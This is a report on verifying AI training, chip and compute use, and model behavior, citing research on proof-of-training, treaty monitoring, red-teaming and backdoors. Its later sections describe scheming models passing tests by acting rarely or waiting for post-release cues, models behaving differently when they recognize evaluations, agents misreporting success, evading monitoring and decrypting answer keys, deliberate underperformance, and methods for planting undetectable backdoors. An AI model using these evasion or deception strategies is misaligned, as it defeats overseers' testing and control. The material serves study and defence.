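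*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) responds to the earlier attacks with *proof-of-training-data*, in which the developer commits to the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs chosen segments as before. One of two added checks requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data, which leaves the developer much less freedom to fabricate a training history.

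The other check uses the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on data it has just seen. The verifier tests each checkpoint on the data that the developer says came just before it. If the model does no better on that data than on other text, the developer probably didn't use it. The verifier can run this test on the whole record without repeating the training. Choi and colleagues report that their checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

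Another response is to remove the allowance for rounding differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that trains with extra precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that might differ between machines. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for GPT-2 and an image model, so a verifier could require an exact match. But someone still has to repeat the training, and the method hasn't been shown to work at the scale of today's largest models.

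### Showing that data was not used

A developer may need to show that it did not train on a certain document, such as a copyrighted book, the questions in a safety test, or the drafts in the Navier–Stokes dispute. This is much harder than showing that it used a document, and requires evidence for three claims:

- The document is not in the dataset that the developer committed to.
- Training on that dataset produced the model.
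- No other data entered the training.

A non-membership proof can establish the first claim for an exact copy, but it can't rule out a paraphrase, a translation, or text written by another model that had read the document. To check for these, someone would have to search the dataset's contents, or the developer would have to prove the result of such a search.

Proof-of-training-data provides evidence for the second claim, but the third is harder to support. Choi and colleagues' memory test can show that declared data was missing from training, but it can't find extra data unless the verifier already suspects a particular document and can test for it. Otherwise, the verifier has to re-run the segment where the extra data entered. If the developer added data in only one of 1,000 segments and the verifier re-runs 20 at random, the chance of picking that segment is 2%.

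The record also has to go back to random starting weights. Many developers start from an existing model and train it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. Even a perfect record of the fine-tuning would not show what the original model learned from.

#### Hardware records of training

Attestation can cover every segment without repeating the training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers. The chip measures the machine's software and signs a record linking the training code, the data and the final weights. Any further training would change the weights' hash, so the record would no longer match the model.

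If the verifier has inspected the code and confirmed that it reads only the declared data, this record can support the claim that no other data was used. However, the record depends on the security of a machine that the developer may own, and has all the weaknesses of attestation. The prototype covers only fine-tuning, and as of 2024 no third party had audited it.

### Forged records and claims of deletion

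A developer could also train on a document and then produce a record that leaves it out. This is possible because different data can produce the same update. Take a model with one weight, *w*, which it uses as its prediction for every example. If training minimizes the average squared error, the slope that determines the update is:

```
2 × (w − average of the batch)
```

A batch containing 0 and 4 has the same average as one containing 2 and 2, so both produce the same update. A developer who trained on 0 and 4 could replace them with 2 and 2 in the record, and the result of a re-run would still match the original.

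Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to real neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. To hide a training example, they found batches that didn't contain it but produced nearly the same update, close enough to pass a check that allows for small numerical errors.

People may ask a company to delete their data and remove its influence on a model, which researchers call *machine unlearning*. The company could leave the model unchanged and present a forged training record that omits the data. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove unlearning from the final weights alone, because the same weights could have come from training with or without the data. So an auditor has to check the procedure the company used to remove the data's influence.

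Later work found forgery harder than these results suggest. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) gave conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same update. Every checkpoint sampled met them, including some that the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. The paper also found that the small errors in a near match grow during training and lead to noticeably different models. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman and colleagues, 2025) found that existing forgeries differed from the real updates by more than rounding errors in honest training would explain, so a careful verifier could detect them.

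The disagreement is largely about how much error a verifier should accept. Accepting more error gives a forger more room to substitute data, but accepting too little means rejecting honest records from different hardware. Exact re-runs would avoid this trade-off. It also helps if the company committed to its training record before anyone asked for deletion, because it then can't rewrite the record to leave out the person's data. But this doesn't stop a company that planned the forgery from the start.

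### Newer work on verified training

Developers can already check some of the work that goes into training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned from scored attempts at tasks. Untrusted computers generated these attempts in batches. Validators used TOPLOC to check the batches up to 100 times faster than the computers had produced them, and could save more time by checking only a random sample. The system rewarded valid batches and penalized invalid ones.

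The computers' owners didn't know which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to be honest on all of them. Rare checks deter cheating only if the penalty is large. If validators check 1% of batches and always recognize a bad one, the penalty has to be about 100 times what the owner saves by cheating on one batch. These checks cover the attempts the model learned from, but not the updates to its weights.

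*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model performs, without using the training record. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then gives a zero-knowledge proof of the model's score. Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and verifying the proof took less than half a second. At that speed, proving 300 tests one after another would take about 11 hours. If the model passed all 300, that would be enough to show a failure rate below about 1% on similar tests.

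Although Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, it doesn't show which data or updates produced the model. An auditor can get some evidence about whether the model was trained on a particular document by requesting a proof of how well the committed model predicts it. If the score is unusually high, the model may have memorized the document. An ordinary score is weaker evidence that the document wasn't used, because a model can learn from a document without memorizing enough of it for this test to detect.

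## Ruling out undeclared computing

A developer can prove which code and data it used on its declared machines and still train a forbidden model on undeclared ones. All its proofs would be valid, because they cover only the work it chose to submit. To rule this out, a verifier has to know about every large group of AI chips and how each group was used.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's nuclear declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it lists is accurate, and *complete*, meaning that it leaves nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts this distinction to computing. A declaration can be incomplete because it omits chips or because it omits work done on declared chips. A cheating developer will choose whichever omission is harder to detect, so the verifier's chance of catching the developer is roughly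 that of the weaker check.

### How inspectors balance quantities

At a declared nuclear plant, inspectors compare the material that should be there with the material they measure:

```
unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock
```

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 590 kg. The missing 10 kg could be a measurement error, but the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. If the plant can measure 8,000 kg only to within 1%, the error could be up to 80 kg, so the balance alone can't rule out theft. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and check new buildings for hidden rooms and pipes.

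AI chips are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units, but the work they do is harder to measure. A verifier needs separate accounts of the chips and the hours they run.

### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes tracking every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored site. This is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits.

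Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, but would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI surveyed only large, visible data centers and located 15% of the chips.

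Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips, but the sample can't include a chip that never entered the register. They also have to search for undeclared sites, which gets harder as the sites get smaller. The table measures size by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip:

| Size of site | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
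| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site in its test sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A satellite search that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence that there are no small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned it into a data center.

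### Accounting for working hours

At declared sites, the verifier compares the time the chips were available with the time the declared work needed. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Count the operations in the declared work, after confirming it by re-running samples, and divide by the fastest rate the chips could realistically achieve.
- Estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use, and compare it with the declared number.
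- Check whether each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic matches its declared job.

None of these is precise, because a chip's rate of work is hard to infer from outside. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may achieve anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum.

### A gap of 8%

Suppose a developer declares 10,000 H100s, and its certified work for one month accounts for 92% of their capacity. The chips were available for 7.2 million chip-hours, so 576,000 are unexplained. That is enough for 800 chips to work all month, or for the whole cluster to work for 58 hours. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that:

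```
576,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.5 × 10^15 = about 10^24 operations
```

This is about 12 times the computation needed to train Llama-2-7B. Whether it matters depends on the limit set for training runs. Among the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest bans runs above 10^24 operations, and two others set the limit at 10^27. A run hidden in the gap would take one month at the lower limit and about 80 years at the higher one.

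An honest developer may be unable to account for all the computing the verifier expects from its chips. Chips break down or sit idle between jobs, and the verifier may have overestimated their efficiency. If the verifier assumes that the chips run at 50% of their maximum speed, a developer who ran them all month at 46% could account for only 46/50, or 92%, of the expected computing.

Underestimating the developer's efficiency is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the verifier assumes 46% and the developer achieves 50%, the declared work can appear to account for all the capacity while using only 92% of the hours, which leaves 8% for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high efficiency and, where necessary, helping honest developers reach it.

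The verifier next breaks down the gap. Suppose power meters show that 300 of the chips were off all month for repairs. That explains 3 percentage points of the gap and leaves enough capacity for about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This is below the 10^24 limit, but a secret run could continue the next month and pass it, so the verifier has to add up the unexplained hours from month to month.

If the developer can't explain the rest, Baker and colleagues suggest a focused investigation of the chips or staff involved, followed by more intrusive tests. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer turn the chips off during the investigation.

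### Power, traffic and timing

Power readings can help show whether the missing hours went into training. In most large training runs, the chips compute an update, exchange results and start the next update together, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm as its speed drifts. In simulations where the operator claimed to be only running models and did nothing to disguise the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

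An operator can disguise the rhythm by greatly varying the amount of work in each update. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a day of observation the method still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

If a verifier starts with a 10% estimate that the developer is training in secret, a day with no detection lowers it to about 1.4%, even if the developer uses this disguise. But the 1.4% figure relies on simulated detection rates, and a run on 800 of 10,000 chips would produce a fainter rhythm than one on the whole cluster. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to a real NVIDIA H200.

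#### Recording everything that leaves

Network records can make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving. The verifier keeps the hashes and later picks some at random. For each one, the developer must send the original data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it. By the spot-check formula, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreports 0.1% of the records.

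A developer could also hide data in the timing of messages or in unused header fields, so the device changes the timing and overwrites those fields. An optical splitter copies the outgoing hashes to the developer, who can confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design requires guards or cameras to ensure that no cable bypasses the device, and it does not cover undeclared sites.

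#### Testing the chips themselves

A verifier can also send a chip a task and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tasks. Three are calculations that take longer when the chip is also running a language model, but they use a lot of power and slow the chip's normal work.

The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills most of the memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives late. With 60 GB of data on an H100, this caused an easily detected delay of more than 350 milliseconds. The test used little power, but it left little memory for other work, so it would best suit chips that a developer says are idle. Monfared and colleagues did not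 measure error rates against an operator trying to cheat, and they say the tests do not prove what work a chip did.

Timing can also help confirm that a registered chip is still where it should be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each part of a chip took to reach different areas of memory. The pattern stayed stable through six hours of heavy use and differed between two NVIDIA models. The paper did not test two chips of the same model, but it cites earlier work that could tell such chips apart.

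A verifier can estimate where a chip is by timing signals sent to it and back from computers in known places. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 km of the computer that sent the signal. Combining many such measurements placed one chip within 44 km of its claimed site. A quick reply shows that the chip is near, because the operator can't make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply shows very little, because the operator may have delayed it. The operator can also refuse to run the test.

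### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. If fully developed, each layer would check both declared and undeclared computing, so a developer would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it adds | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A direct record of each chip's code and data | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips that doesn't rely on the chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
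| Power meters and other sensors | An outside estimate of the total work | Converting readings into amounts of work is an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from insiders, including about hidden sites | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the developer's cooperation | Already exists, but outsiders can't easily check it |

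The layers also cover each other's gaps. Sensors can estimate how much work the chips did but can't show whether the developer described it accurately, so Baker and colleagues combine sensors with re-running samples of the work. Defeating a technical layer takes engineers, and any of them might report the attempt.

Large projects have many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, for example. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI systems may replace many of the engineers who could have reported it.

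Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They estimate the cost of some parts of the system but not of any whole layer. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one on every chip, although one per server rack would be enough if the verifier accepted larger errors. Storing users' data for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a model.

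### Chips that refuse non-compliant work

Power meters and network taps work only at sites the verifier knows about. A *compliance-locked* chip would block forbidden work wherever it is, including at hidden sites. In one version, the chip slows down unless it regularly receives a license signed by the verifier, who issues licenses only after checking a signed record of the chip's recent work. A secret data center could not submit its records without revealing itself, so its chips would soon become useless.

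The lock doesn't affect chips made without it, so the verifier would still have to find older clusters and monitor the factories. Baker and colleagues suggest that tamper-proof server enclosures could add a lock from outside the chip.

The operator of a secret site holds the chips and can try to break the lock undisturbed, as the TEE.fail researchers did with attestation. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's protective hardware technologies. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with software updates, but a flaw in the circuits stays until someone replaces the chip.

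Whoever issues the licenses could also abuse that power to shut down another country's AI industry. An agreement could require several parties to approve any refusal. Alternatively, a few of the developer's own chips could issue the licenses while the verifier monitors them. The verifier would then know about every licensed chip but could not disable any.

Finally, the checks require access to secret models, code and users' data. Secure hardware could show the verifier only a "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues would also apply the rules only to clusters with the computing power of thousands of leading AI chips. A much lower threshold would intrude on consumer hardware, since 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. But pressure to lower the threshold will grow, because better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model.

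## Why a verified model can still misbehave

A developer that passes every check described so far has shown which model ran, which chips it ran on, and perhaps which data it was trained on. None of this shows that the model is honest. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that a particular set of weights produced an answer, but the proof is equally valid if the answer is a lie. Hardware can attest to a model's score on a safety test, but that score is useful only if it predicts how the model will behave on prompts that nobody has tried.

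### Searching for bad behavior

In behavioral red-teaming, testers look for prompts that make a model do something very bad, then study the worst results before deciding whether to release the model. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers whether this testing can rule out *scheming*, in which a model intentionally works against its developer's safety measures.

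Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, and wants a test that blocks 95% of scheming models and only 10% of honest ones. That would leave about a 1% chance of releasing a schemer. Honest models would have to pass such a test roughly 20 times as often as scheming ones. A Redwood Research author guesses that red-teaming might achieve a ratio of 2, which would lower the estimated chance of scheming only from 20% to 11%, and doubts that it can reach 10.

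The ratio of 2 is a judgment, not a measurement. The reason for it is that a scheming model could pass the tests with either of two simple strategies:

- **Waiting for proof that the situation is real.** A model that works as a research agent might act only when its context holds a million tokens of papers, code and experimental results from after its release. Testers would struggle to fake that much material without a giveaway.
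- **Acting very rarely.** Suppose testers try a million prompts and users later send a billion. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 100 million has a 1% chance of misbehaving during the tests, but will do so about ten times in use.

A model can pass its tests by misbehaving only rarely, even if it can't tell tests from real use. This strategy fails when the model will get only a few chances to cause serious harm, because it would then probably not take any of them.

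Searching harder for prompts that trigger bad behavior makes the results difficult to interpret. Automated methods can push almost any model into bad behavior, so what they find may be only an ordinary weakness. If the search finds nothing, the testers still don't know whether it would have caught a scheming model. Developers also train models on similar prompts to make them resist misuse, which weakens the evidence further because a scheming model might learn to recognize such prompts.

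Redwood Research also expects developers to resist committing to a decision rule in advance, because the results will be messy. Without such a rule, developers can report whatever conclusion they prefer. Red-teaming can still catch a model that schemes carelessly, and a deliberate escape attempt would be strong evidence of scheming. For a responsible developer in a hurry, the article recommends some red-teaming and three times as much effort on other measures that limit the harm a scheming model could do.

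### Models that recognize tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects their results.

The article's most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often the model took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. Some of o3's good behavior therefore depended on its reasoning about being tested.

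Evaluators can't find every case by reading what a model writes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but an analysis of its internal activity found signs of awareness in 6.5%. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have:

- the model's unedited reasoning and internal activity
- permission to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards
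- any tools the developer uses to suppress the model's sense of being tested

Apollo Research tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from this access. But an evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers could not have run the o3 experiment.

#### How common is it?

Other measurements find widespread evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple statistical classifier to the internal activity of six models. For every model, the classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation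 awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous author cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

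A drop in how often models mention being tested is also hard to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized just as many but mentioned it less often.

#### How does it change behavior?

A model sometimes behaves much better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.

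Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a different pattern at OpenAI when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

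A test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and can also misrepresent its abilities. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answer key.

### Tests drawn from real use

The best case for testing comes from replacing invented scenarios with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the steps of OpenAI's deployment simulation, which does this:

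1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehavior and look for new ones.
4. The resulting rates serve as forecasts, which the researchers compare with real use after release.

These simulated conversations were much harder to recognize as tests than traditional tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each set of traditional tests.

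When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

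Outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data.

Redwood Research describes two strategies that a model could use to avoid being caught in tests, even when the prompts are realistic. The model could misbehave very rarely. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The model could also wait to misbehave until it sees evidence of events after its release, which old conversations don't contain.

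Developers can also monitor real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share. This kind of check measures how agents behave in real use rather than in tests, but it finds misbehavior only after it has happened.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

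Access to a model's internals can reveal things that testing misses, but it can't guarantee that the model is safe if whoever trained it is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a trainer can hide a *backdoor*, a mechanism that changes the model's answer when the input contains a secret signal.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests. But the company can sell applicants a service that slightly changes their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model always approves them.

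One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. In simplified form:

1. The trainer generates a private key and a public key.
2. The trainer adds a component to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the input.
3. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, so running more tests doesn't help. But the proof covers only black-box access, in which the inspector can send inputs and see outputs. Someone who can read the weights might find the component that checks signatures.

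A different version works even against *white-box* access, in which the inspector also sees the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that start with a layer of random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret direction in it. The numbers look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the direction, but the trainer can change the model's answer by moving the input slightly along it.

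| | Black-box version | White-box version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier Feature models and networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| What the inspector sees | Outputs for chosen inputs | Outputs, weights and training data |
| What must be hard for computers | Forging digital signatures | Continuous Learning With Errors or Sparse PCA, two problems of finding hidden structure in random-looking data |

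Cryptographers widely believe that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing whether a model has a backdoor. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor.

Later papers extended the white-box result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, as long as the trainer then scrambles the model's program with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) say in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the form of obfuscation it needs is still impractical. Their method hides a backdoor in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to the weights and covering it with random noise. On one standard set of images, the backdoor worked at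 least 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing across all the models tested.

#### What the result does not show

These proofs are about a trainer who deliberately builds a backdoor and keeps the key. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors by accident. A model that learned to scheme during training would not have this cryptographic protection, and its internal activity might reveal the scheming. No one has proved the white-box result for language models trained and released in the usual way. Inspecting a model's internals can still be useful, but an inspection that finds nothing can't rule out sabotage by a capable and dishonest trainer.

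Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead. A trainer can plant the white-box backdoor just by rigging the random numbers used in training, so checking the code and data isn't enough. The verifier has to supply the random numbers, generate them jointly with the trainer, or get proof that the trainer drew them fairly. This works if a client specifies the method and pays the trainer only for computing power. It is much harder if the trainer also chooses the method, as AI companies normally do.

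A client can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Training the model a little more may not work, because the signature version can be built to survive such training. Adding random noise to each input can work, but only if the client knows roughly how much the secret signal changes the input.

### Checking the answer or the action

For some tasks, nobody needs to know whether the model is honest, because a separate program can check each answer. Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proofs, so the theorems would be true even if a scheming model had written the proofs.

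A *self-proving model* learns to give each answer together with evidence that a fixed checking program can verify. Suppose a user asks for the largest number that divides both 36 and 84. The model answers 12 and adds the numbers −2 and 1. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 36 and 84, and that:

```
(−2 × 36) + (1 × 84) = 12
```

Any number that divides both 36 and 84 must also divide 84 − 2 × 36 = 12, so their greatest common divisor can't be larger than 12. The model may sometimes fail to produce valid evidence, and the user then rejects the answer. For more complex problems, the checker can ask random follow-up questions, which leaves a small chance that it accepts a wrong answer.

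Test scores describe a model's average performance, but a sound checker verifies each answer separately. Even a model with an undetectable backdoor would have only a small chance of getting a wrong answer past the checker.

A similar approach works for actions. At Zhao's invented firm, the mail gateway could block any email with an attachment to an outside address unless a grant named that recipient and attachment. If the agent had no other way to send email, it couldn't email an unapproved attachment to an outside address. The gateway's rule is short enough for people to inspect or prove correct, and hardware could attest that the approved version was running.

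#### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows only that an answer or program meets its *specification*, the exact statement of what it should do. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of names, but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. To rule it out, the programmer has to add that the output must contain the same names as the input.

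The gateway's rule has a similar gap because it checks the recipient and the attachment but not the text of the email. An agent could attach an approved report and leak another client's account details in the message, and a proof that the gateway enforces its rule would still be valid.

The firm could require each grant to include a hash of the whole email. This would stop the agent from changing the text after approval, but a person would have to notice the account details before approving the email. The rule also wouldn't verify whether a statement in the email was true. Formal checks work best for narrow claims, and nobody has a specification of honesty that a program could apply to everything a model writes.

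Readers need to take the same care with mathematical proofs. Lean can check the steps of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but readers have to read the theorem to see that it covers only fluids under a smooth outside force.

### Safety cases

For broader claims, developers can make a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can combine formal proofs with test results, monitoring, access limits and expert judgment.

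Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests two abilities that a model would need to scheme successfully: working out facts about its own situation and getting around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully in real use, and it applies this argument to the latest Gemini models at the time.

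The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm doesn't require the model to have good intentions, but it does require tests that bring out the model's full abilities, and testers can't be sure that theirs do. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *Safety by Measurement* that a model might also deliberately underperform. Many models already recognize when they are being tested. The argument also no longer holds once models become capable enough to cause harm.

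A developer can instead argue from *control* by showing that its safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were scheming. Redwood Research considers arguments from inability or control much stronger than arguments from red-teaming. A gateway that blocks unapproved attachments could be part of a control argument, but the developer would also need evidence about every other way the agent could cause harm.

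People can disagree about how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and new evidence can change the conclusion. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become less certain because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

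## Who checks the evidence, and what a developer's silence shows

A developer writes its own safety case and chooses which evidence to publish, so outsiders have to decide how to interpret anything it leaves out. They may also have to rely on an assessor who has seen more of the evidence than they have.

### When silence is a bad sign

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when a seller's silence reveals a bad product. They assumed that the seller knows how good the product is, can prove it at no cost and can't fake the proof, and that buyers know all this.

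Suppose three AI companies have run the same safety test and scored 90, 60 and 30 out of 100. Customers know the three scores but not which company got which, and they pay more for a higher expected score.

1. If no company publishes, customers expect a score of 60 from each. The company with 90 therefore gains by publishing.
2. Customers now expect an average of 45 from the other two, so the company with 60 gains by publishing too.
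3. Only one company is still silent, and customers can work out that it scored 30.

Economists call this process *unraveling*. It works for any number of companies, even if no law requires them to publish, because the best of the silent ones would always rather prove its score than be taken for average.

### Why silence is often hard to interpret

Unraveling stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose that proving a score costs a company as much as 20 points are worth. The company with 90 still publishes, since the 70 it keeps is better than the 60 it would get if everyone stayed silent. The company with 60 would keep only 40 by publishing, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent, so it stays silent and customers can't distinguish it from the company with 30. At a cost of 50 points, no company publishes.

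A developer's silence is more suspicious when the proof would have been easy to provide. Attestation now barely slows a well-configured model, so speed is a poor excuse for not attesting to which model ran. Zero-knowledge proofs are still slow enough that a developer can reasonably decline to provide one for every answer.

Customers may also not know whether a company has any evidence to publish. Suppose proof is free again, the three scores are equally likely, and each company has a 50% chance of never having run the test, which it can't prove. If a customer considers one silent company without its rivals, there is a 75% chance that it has no result and a 25% chance that it is hiding a 30. The customer therefore expects a score of 52.5, so a company with a 30 looks better by staying silent.

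A developer can create this doubt by skipping tests it expects to go badly. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledges that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for risks. Registering each test in advance would help, as it does for sealed forecasts. A legal duty to keep logs, such as the EU's for high-risk systems, also helps because outsiders then know that a record should exist.

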